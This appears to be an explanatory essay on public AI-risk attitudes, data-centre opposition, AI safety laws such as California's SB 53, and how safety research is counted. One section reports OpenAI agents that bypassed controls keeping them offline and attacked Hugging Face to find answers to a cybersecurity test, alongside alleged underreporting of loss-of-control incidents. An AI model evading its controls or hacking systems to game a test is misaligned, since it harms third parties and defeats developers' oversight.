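| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
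| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where every estimate was slightly positive. This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people much less worried about present harms.

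The experiments did not test whether months of such headlines would have an effect, or whether talk of extinction changes how legislators spend their time or funders spend their money. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

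If the headlines had only stirred up general unease, worry about immediate harms should also have risen, in proportion to its loading. If they had changed only beliefs about catastrophe, that worry should have stayed the same. In the first experiment, it rose about two-thirds as much as worry about existential harm did. In the third, it rose about half as much, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Some worry may therefore spill over from one fear to the other, but these data cannot establish how much. Hoes and Gilardi also found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, which counts against treating them as the same fear.

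Showing that fear of extinction stands in for fear about jobs would require the opposite result, that news about lost jobs makes people more afraid of extinction. One group read only about present harms, and the data are public, so other researchers could check for this effect.

Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but they rated its impact, if it happened, about the same. This is odd, because someone who took the end of humanity literally would presumably rate its impact far higher than that of biased software. The scale may have left no room for that difference, since people who give bias a 9 can only give extinction a 10. Or some participants may have used the numbers to express how they felt about AI in general.

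### How wording changes the polls

In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This result does not establish that extinction is one of the public's main fears, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen, and the question did not measure how this concern compared with their other worries.

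Extinction ranks lower when researchers compare it with other worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which most people were fairly optimistic and disagreed with extremely negative statements about AI. These findings are compatible with the Quinnipiac figure. A person can reject the claim that AI will bring disaster, feel somewhat concerned that it might, and still make time for a meeting only if it is about the local school.

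An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 comes closer to measuring general anxiety about AI, because its question named no particular harm. It found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. People who feared for their jobs, their children or the human race could all give the same answer. Our World in Data compared five surveys with different questions and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all of them. Overall opinion of AI therefore seems to depend much less on question wording than the ranking of particular dangers does.

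*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey that presented people with situations in which someone might use AI and let them name the dangers in their own words. Participants named a wide range, although earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few risks to society. The situations probably reminded them of risks, so the results are better evidence of what people can recognise as a risk than of what they worry about most.

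### The revolt against data centres

Fighting a data centre takes more time, and sometimes more money, than answering a poll. Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, report that more than 800 groups in 49 American states are fighting about 1,500 planned data centres. Opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

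Many commentators think opposition to data centres is mainly about wider concerns. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the disputes over land as "a proxy for broader public anxiety" about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an August 2026 essay that puts local opposition at 75%, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that people dislike AI, large technology companies, big money, the collection of their data and new construction in general, and that a data centre combines all of these while offering few jobs. On this view, complaints about water or noise are mostly what people "latch onto".

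The essay's best evidence is that data centres now have less public support than coal plants, although coal smoke kills people who live nearby. If physical harm were all that mattered, coal plants should be less popular. But the essay also mentions that power lines, which it considers almost harmless, are nearly as unpopular as coal plants. Power lines have little to do with artificial minds, so their unpopularity suggests that many people object to any large structure near their homes, and that a good part of the opposition to data centres would exist without AI.

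The essay also argues that facts change few minds, because the stated complaint was never the real one. It quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who travelled to towns with data-centre disputes for *No data centers in my backyard*. When Sun asked residents about cooling systems that reuse water, millions in taxes or a thousand new jobs, they gave the same reply, "I don't believe them".

Persistence of this kind is one of the four signs of a proxy, but here it is weak evidence. A resident who doesn't believe that a plant will reuse its water may still care a great deal about water, and for that resident the technical question isn't settled. The distrust may also have local causes. Some developers asked farmers and local officials to sign agreements not to discuss their projects, and people who learn that their neighbours have signed one have a reason to doubt what the company says afterwards.

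### The objection that data centres are the issue

Others take the complaints at face value. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, argues that sceptics of data centres are worried about local effects, not AI. The blogger Andy Masley holds that people oppose data centres because they believe specific claims about local effects, and he thinks many of those claims are false. On this view, years of news coverage about water and electricity have persuaded people that data centres harm the areas around them. The opposition would then be an availability cascade, like the alarm over Love Canal.

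The Gallup report gives this view some support. The commentator Zac Hill, quoted in the August essay, says that at most 41% of the opposition has to do with AI and only 14% comes directly from negative views of AI itself. Since 70% of Americans were opposed, that 14% is about one American in ten. The essay answers that people don't know why they are opposed. That may be true of some people, and psychologists have good reasons to distrust what people say about their own motives. But anyone who relies on this answer can't use stated reasons as evidence at all, including those of people who say they oppose data centres because they hate AI.

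Masley also pointed to polls in which Americans disliked "Big Tech" but liked individual technology companies. If they like Google, hatred of technology companies doesn't seem to explain why they would fight a Google data centre. One reader of his essay replied that people may like using Google to answer their questions and still resent a large company moving into their town uninvited. Another noted that one of the polls was from 2021, though Masley said more recent figures were similar.

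Masley's readers found a more serious problem in a poll by the Rainey Center. After hearing that data centres can recycle water, 37% of respondents said they had become more supportive and 6% said less. The center subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a 31-point swing in support, which Masley repeated. But someone who moves from strong opposition to slightly weaker opposition has become "more supportive" without changing sides. Other arguments, including a claim that AI can fight inflation, produced similar shifts. Respondents may have been agreeing with whatever they had last read, so the poll is weak evidence about whether water was their real concern.

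Whether fears about water are justified depends on where the data centre is. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, calls local concerns about data centres "some real, some overstated". The August essay goes further and calls the fear of water use a moral panic, though it accepts that electricity prices need a real remedy. People who dismiss the worry about water often rely on national totals, which are a poor guide to the effect on one town. For example, a hypothetical data centre that used a hundred-thousandth of the country's water could use a fifth of the supply in a small, dry county.

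In Box Elder County, Utah, where nearly 80% of voters chose Donald Trump in 2024, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre data-centre project partly because they fear for the Great Salt Lake, which is already drying up. To judge the risk to the lake, they would need to know how the data centre will be cooled, where its water will come from and who else depends on that water. National averages don't include these details. Likewise, a shortage in Utah is no reason to think that a data centre in a wet region will cause one.

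Electricity bills are another ordinary reason to object. The sociologist Dana Fisher told Teirstein and Yoder that the war with Iran had raised energy prices and made people more alert to anything that might push up their bills.

One of Masley's readers imagined a company abandoning its plans for a data centre and promising to build an even larger one in Ohio. The reader expected this to satisfy most protesters at the original site, although it should not satisfy anyone whose real fear was AI, because the computers in Ohio would do the same work. Another reader observed that online critics nearly always complain about other people's bills rather than their own, which might suggest that something beyond local harm is driving them. A third reader pointed out in reply that companies are planning far more data centres than they have built, so most of the people who expect to be harmed have not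 been harmed yet.

Pollsters could separate the two explanations better by describing the same building to everyone, with the same water use, noise and number of jobs, but telling some people it will run AI and others it will store hospital records. The difference in opposition between the groups would show how much AI adds. A reader of Masley's essay says that AI data centres poll noticeably worse than others. If a controlled comparison confirmed this, both sides would be partly right, and they could argue about the size of the difference instead of what people secretly think.

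### Why a council vote attracts other grievances

Americans cannot vote on whether a company trains a more powerful model, who owns it or whose job it replaces, but they can ask a council to refuse a data centre. In June 2026 the voters of Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres from their city, in a measure that referred to air quality, drinking water and public health. Similarly, in 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say over the future of genetics but could stop Harvard's laboratory for a while.

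People can also vote against a data centre for different reasons. Teirstein and Yoder found people who had turned up because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. Republican officials talked more about tax breaks and strain on the electricity grid, and Democrats more about the environment. In one survey, only 7% of voters trusted the heads of technology companies to make decisions that affect their lives. These opponents would probably split if they had to write a law on AI.

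There is a precedent from 1965, when the American government considered a proposal for a National Data Center. The privacy scholar Arthur Miller described such proposals as a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution". Hill cited this episode to argue that the present fight is only loosely connected to AI. The August essay draws nearly the opposite lesson, that people attack a building or an institution because they cannot attack a technology. But a central store of personal records was itself a threat to privacy, so its opponents may have been worried about exactly what it was for.

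Some opponents of data centres deliberately use the council to slow AI down. They oppose the buildings because AI needs them and a town can refuse them. At the hearing, they may talk about noise because the council can act on it, as opponents of GM crops talked about safety. An observer would find it hard to tell them from neighbours who just want to sleep.

The tactic has drawbacks even for people who share the wider worry. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, accept that concerns about land and energy prices are legitimate but fear that the focus on data centres obscures the political and financial power of AI companies. A company that pays for its own electricity and builds a quieter plant could win over a town and remain just as powerful. The August essay, whose author wants more data centres in America, warns that companies will build them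 in places such as the United Arab Emirates instead. If so, a town can block a data centre without slowing AI.

### When "proxy" becomes a way to dismiss people

Another of Masley's readers extended the objection beyond data centres, writing that complaints about immigration are mostly about immigration, and complaints about a new housing development are about that development. The reader asked why so many sophisticated people assume that others don't mean what they say.

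Calling a complaint a stand-in for wider fears does harm when it becomes a reason not to address the complaint. A developer who decides that protesters are really afraid of AI has an excuse not to make a data centre's fans quieter. Commentators also tend to read their own concerns into other people's. Someone who worries about corporate power sees a protest against it, while someone who worries about superintelligence sees an instinct that machines are dangerous. Commentators seldom look for wider motives among supporters, although a mayor who welcomes a data centre for its tax revenue may also be moved by a general faith in progress.

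Taking complaints literally can be dismissive too. If officials answer every objection with better figures on water, they may miss people's other questions, as British officials did with GM food. Masley assumes residents mean what they say, which is more respectful than telling them what they secretly feel, but also says that much of what they believe is false.

A company that suspects a wider grievance can still deal with the stated one. It could guarantee in writing that household bills will not rise, let an independent engineer measure water use and noise, and publish its agreements with local officials. If the opposition then faded, residents had been complaining about the data centre itself. If it stayed as strong among residents who believed the guarantees, the company would have good reason to ask them what else was wrong.

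## How narrow risks get written into law and public institutions

Town councillors can each vote against a data centre for a different reason, but legislators who want to restrict AI itself have to write a rule that a court can apply. The rule has to define a harm, give someone a duty to prevent it, and include a way to check whether they did. Fears about losing a job or about the power of a few companies are hard to put in this form. For example, thousands of employers may each lawfully use AI to cut a few posts, and economists will dispute how many of those posts would have gone anyway.

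Legislators can sometimes respond to a broad fear, such as losing work, by addressing a small part of the problem. A 1988 American law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The law protects workers from being surprised by a layoff but doesn't prevent them from losing their jobs.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

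The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), never mentions extinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
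- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If AI put a million Californians out of work over five years, that would not count as a catastrophe under the law. A stock market crash would not count either, because the law excludes falls in share prices.

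SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

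CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that only companies above the revenue threshold must comply. Smaller developers of covered models do have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 15 days, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

Computing power is easy to count but doesn't measure danger. The legislators conceded that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. NIH's 1976 ranking of gene-splicing experiments drew a similar objection that no measurement of risk supported it.

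SB 53 also addresses wider concerns, in a part that places no duty on any AI company. This part proposes a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to make AI development more "equitable" by giving more people access to computing power. Unions would fill three of the 14 seats on the planning group. The part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

According to CalMatters, SB 53's supporters included the Service Employees International Union as well as groups worried about AI going rogue. The union may have backed a narrow rule because of a broader fear of automation. It also had more direct reasons, since the law protects whistleblowers and gives organised labour seats on the consortium planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

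### An attack that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

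Legislators had named hacking and loss of control among their reasons for passing SB 53. Yet state officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions may explain why. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas this attack exposed five customer datasets. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

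In November the attorney general sued OpenAI under two broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment.

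So the state used vague laws in a case that its precise law did not cover. This counts against the idea that only a narrowly defined risk can support a legal claim. But no court has yet ruled on whether the nuisance law applies, and a company could not have learned from it beforehand what tests to run.

### The four risks in the European code

The European Union's AI Act has special obligations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

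The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting what people believe or do on a large scale or in high-stakes decisions. They must also look for other risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organisation, notes that these include threats to fundamental rights, the well-being of society and democratic processes. The European code is therefore broader than SB 53, but each company decides which additional risks its model poses.

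The code is still voluntary in late 2026, but the obligations behind it are mandatory. Under the Act, the Commission has had the power to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

Neither SB 53 nor the list of four covers employment, although messages about jobs and children moved Americans more than messages about extinction. Governments have mostly addressed jobs in non-binding texts. In the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), for example, they acknowledged that AI "will have implications for the workforce".

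| Concern | What harm counts | Who is responsible | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, under SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Published plans, test summaries and incident reports |
| Sexual deepfakes, under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | An intimate image published without consent | The person who publishes it and the platform that hosts it | Whether the platform removes it within 48 hours |
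| Lost jobs | Unclear, because AI is one cause among several | Developers, employers and customers all contribute | No agreed test |
| Concentrated power | Unclear, because people disagree about how much is too much | Companies, investors and governments all contribute | Market share, which misses political influence |

Competition law shows that legislators can act on the fear of corporate power in the last row. They would have to decide which form of power to address, because people who fear a company's influence over ministers want different measures from people who fear its prices.

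### The institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The United States announced an institute the same month. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025.

| | Stated remit in 2023 | Stated remit after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute | All risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with loss of control still included |
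| United States: AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Standards for safety, security and testing, and for identifying AI-generated content | Voluntary standards, and tests for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The stated remit did shrink, but Kyle may still have been right about how the staff had spent their time, because a launch announcement doesn't show what they went on to do.

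Kyle still warned of the most speculative danger after the change, saying that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He left out bias, which is comparatively easy to define. Discrimination law already describes the harm and who is liable, and researchers can compare a model's errors across groups of people. Ministers therefore can't have dropped bias because they needed a testable harm. They more likely dropped it because bias and free speech had become politically contentious, whereas almost nobody objects to work against biological weapons.

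AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, objected to the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a move towards using advanced AI for military purposes, and argued that such systems could threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. AI Now often writes about corporate power, but it made this argument partly in the government's own terms. It may have chosen those terms for effect, though it had researched these weaknesses and had reason to make the argument sincerely.

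American officials avoided the word "safety" for a time. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to refocus discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Ten months later, Kratsios was present when AI companies agreed on dates for hiring safety auditors.

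### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. The two-page accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause on break-ins to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed.

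Each company agreed to control these risks, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that followed in December:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
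| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first board review |

The auditors have no deadline, and the accord carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents. A year later, the six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors within weeks. Unless the auditing industry has grown faster than the Assembly expected, the first audits will be superficial.

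People outside the companies may not be able to tell which. The accord is public, but the administration has kept confidential a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). SB 53 also keeps incident reports out of public records, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. These arrangements protect trade secrets and security, but they do little to reassure people who mainly worry that companies and officials decide such matters in private.

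### Demand for tests

Once a law or an accord names a risk, companies need a way to measure it. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results. This requires tests of whether a model can help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape control, but not of how it will affect employment.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a legal list of risks can end up in a company's procedures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer and drew mainly on the European code. Public bodies have also organised work around particular risks. When the British institute changed its name, it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global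 Strategies*, the renamed American centre is to develop standards for secure AI agents.

Companies' own safety policies also influenced the laws. METR's second source was a list of elements common to the policies that companies had already published, and California's legislators wrote that the major developers had adopted such policies voluntarily. So the laws partly turned existing tests into obligations, and companies would have kept running many of those tests anyway. The laws have a clearer effect on the risks that the lists omit, since a researcher who wants to measure a model's effect on wages can't point to a developer that needs the result to comply.

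### Who gains from narrow rules

SB 53 reserves its costly duties for large companies, with the stated aim of avoiding "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." This makes it a poor example of what critics often argue about such laws, that they suit the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and testers when smaller rivals can't.

A better version of the charge is that the law requires little of the companies it covers. They must follow safety plans that they write themselves. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to objections by dropping the audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New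 York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. One change strengthened the law by lowering the bar from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen the law after the attack on Hugging Face. This change doesn't fit a simple story of companies writing their own rules. The company may have learned from the attack, and it may also have preferred amending a law it knew to facing a harsher one.

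Supporters of narrow rules reply that enforcement has to start somewhere, and SB 53 has already given critics legal grounds for complaint. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Without a legal duty to publish, the group could have complained only of a broken promise. But the episode also supports ARI's prediction, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

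The reply is persuasive only if legislators later extend the rules. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review doesn't cover the definitions of a catastrophic risk or a reportable incident, so the legislature would have to revisit those itself. It could start by requiring developers to report whenever their models break into someone else's computers, even if nobody is hurt. That rule would still be narrow, but it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

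## Whether public fear has changed what AI safety research studies

Some critics say that fear of extinction has distorted researchers' choices about which AI risks to study. Research is distorted in this sense if it differs from what researchers should study by some standard. The critics seldom say which standard they are using, and whether the research counts as distorted depends heavily on that standard.

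### Three yardsticks

Research can be compared with experts' estimates of expected harm, the harm on record, or what the public worries about. Suppose researchers write equal numbers of papers on a runaway AI system, which experts believe has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and on biased hospital software, which kills 100 people every year.

The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year from the runaway system and 100 from the software. If papers should be proportional to expected harm, about 91% of them should be about the runaway system, so an equal split gives it too few. After ten years, however, the records will probably show 1,000 deaths from the software and none from the runaway system. If papers should be proportional to recorded deaths, none should be about the runaway system. If they should be proportional to public worry, and half the public worries most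 about each danger, the equal split is right.

A record with no disasters is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. In this example, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster even if the experts are right. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers have to rule out failures that must never happen, so a 99.9% success rate, excellent in most AI research, may not be enough if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe. Navaie compares them to aircraft designers, who aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable accident statistics.

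Expected harm has the opposite weakness. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected toll falls to 10 deaths a year and the software becomes the greater danger, but nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Polls partly measure what people have recently heard about. None of the three measures includes how much good a paper would do, and a very large danger may still be a poor research subject if nobody has a promising idea for reducing it.

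### Safety papers at the main conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the largest recent count, covering 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing.

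| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

A model from another company repeated the first pass on a sample of papers, and its decisions about which to keep matched the first model's for 98% of them. Their results matched less often on which concerns a paper mentioned only in passing, so the exact totals are less certain than the trend.

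Very few of the safety papers were directly about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. One would expect far more if fear of extinction had taken over the field. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses, as jailbreak researchers do) or training models to behave as intended. But many people study interpretability because they hope it will expose a deceptive model, and the count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, such as Anthropic's on its blackmail tests.

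Silva also found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The low figure for safety papers is partly due to the counting rules, which excluded mentions of catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content". A paper on stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people. The figure shows how seldom safety researchers write about present social harms, as Silva intended, but it doesn't measure their concern for people's welfare.

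Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions placed most work on social bias under ethics. Yet several of the papers on race were about safeguards, such as filters for toxic language that wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. These papers presented the problem as one of ethics, although people who build safeguards would presumably want to know whom those safeguards harm.

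### Research on AI after its release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that researchers neglect what happens after companies release their models. They collected papers on generative AI by five leading companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability. They also searched the whole collection for words about high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

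Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' matched the keyword searches. Those totals include papers that weren't about safety. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers and 16 university papers on how models influence behaviour, for instance through flattery or persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers. Keyword searching is crude. The medical search looked for terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper on diagnosis that used neither. But the searches would have to miss many relevant papers for these subjects to be well covered.

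Strauss and colleagues blame commercial motives and a philosophy of existential risk, which locates the danger in the model itself rather than in how people use it. They add that companies rarely share records of how their products behave in use, because the contents could expose them to lawsuits. This lack of access would leave a gap in the research even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. It would also explain why the universities, which have no products to protect, did only slightly better than the companies.

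### How definitions change the count

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a much broader field. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, then added papers connected to 11 influential works. They chose 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates and sorted them by the risks the papers addressed. The largest of the eight groups was about systems that fail when their data are noisy or unusual. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including the classic worry that an AI system might resist correction.

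This is good evidence that many people worked on safety without any reference to extinction. However, the search mostly left out preprints, company reports and the online forums where people worried about extinction often publish. It also looked for any form of the word "robust", which added to the breadth by bringing in a lot of work on noisy data. Silva placed much of such work under reliability instead, so a method for recognising blurred photographs could count as safety research in one study but not in the other.

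Another team, Roytburg and Miller, had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broad definition like this one. Silva compared the two sets of labels. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, Silva's first pass labeled only 27% as safety. It labeled 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two teams agreed far more on which papers were about ethics.

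The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as safety research. By that definition, nearly all of Silva's ethics papers would qualify, and safety's share of conference papers would have grown from about 5% in 2020 to about 12% in 2025, more than doubling instead of increasing 13-fold.

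Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition of AI safety matters because a field's boundaries affect who receives its grants and whom governments consult. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that if people come to think safety means preventing extinction, researchers who doubt the extinction forecasts may stay away from the field, and people who reject those forecasts may reject safety measures too.

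### Research compared with the news

If public fear steers research, the subjects in the news should somewhat resemble the subjects of papers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to list the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table shows their results beside Silva's counts, which are given as shares of the 6,408 safety and ethics papers combined.

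| Subject | News articles that mention it | Papers mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 0.9% (labour and data work) |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 2.9% (misinformation and public discourse) |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Discrimination | 13.0% | 27.7% (fairness and discrimination) |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 7.2% | 0.4% (control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risks) |
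| The environment | 1.9% | 0.5% (environmental and societal impact) |

The columns are only roughly comparable. A news article could mention several harms, while each paper had one main subject. Economists who study automation do not usually publish at machine learning conferences, and the row on threats to existence leaves out interpretability papers whose authors had extinction in mind. The language model was also only moderately accurate at classifying the news. Allaham and colleagues checked 1,060 of its decisions and found about 15% plainly wrong.

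Even so, the differences are too large for these problems alone to explain. Journalists wrote most about jobs and political deception, while conference researchers worked far more on discrimination. Researchers may have chosen discrimination partly because it is much easier to measure than job losses. There is also little evidence in the news coverage that extinction crowded out everything else, since it appeared in only about one article in 14 during a period that included the open letters of 2023.

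*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, looks more closely at six countries. The two studies used the same news database and years, so they are not independent, but the language model did much better with this study's categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones, so a researcher who wanted to follow public concern would first have to choose a country.

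People can also use the same label for different fears. American outlets on the right were the most likely to write about discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% on the left. But they often meant chatbots that favour left-wing sources, whereas outlets on the left wrote about mortgage software that turns away applicants of colour. Both would support research on bias, but they would probably disagree about whether a particular study had addressed it.

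### Who has paid for safety research

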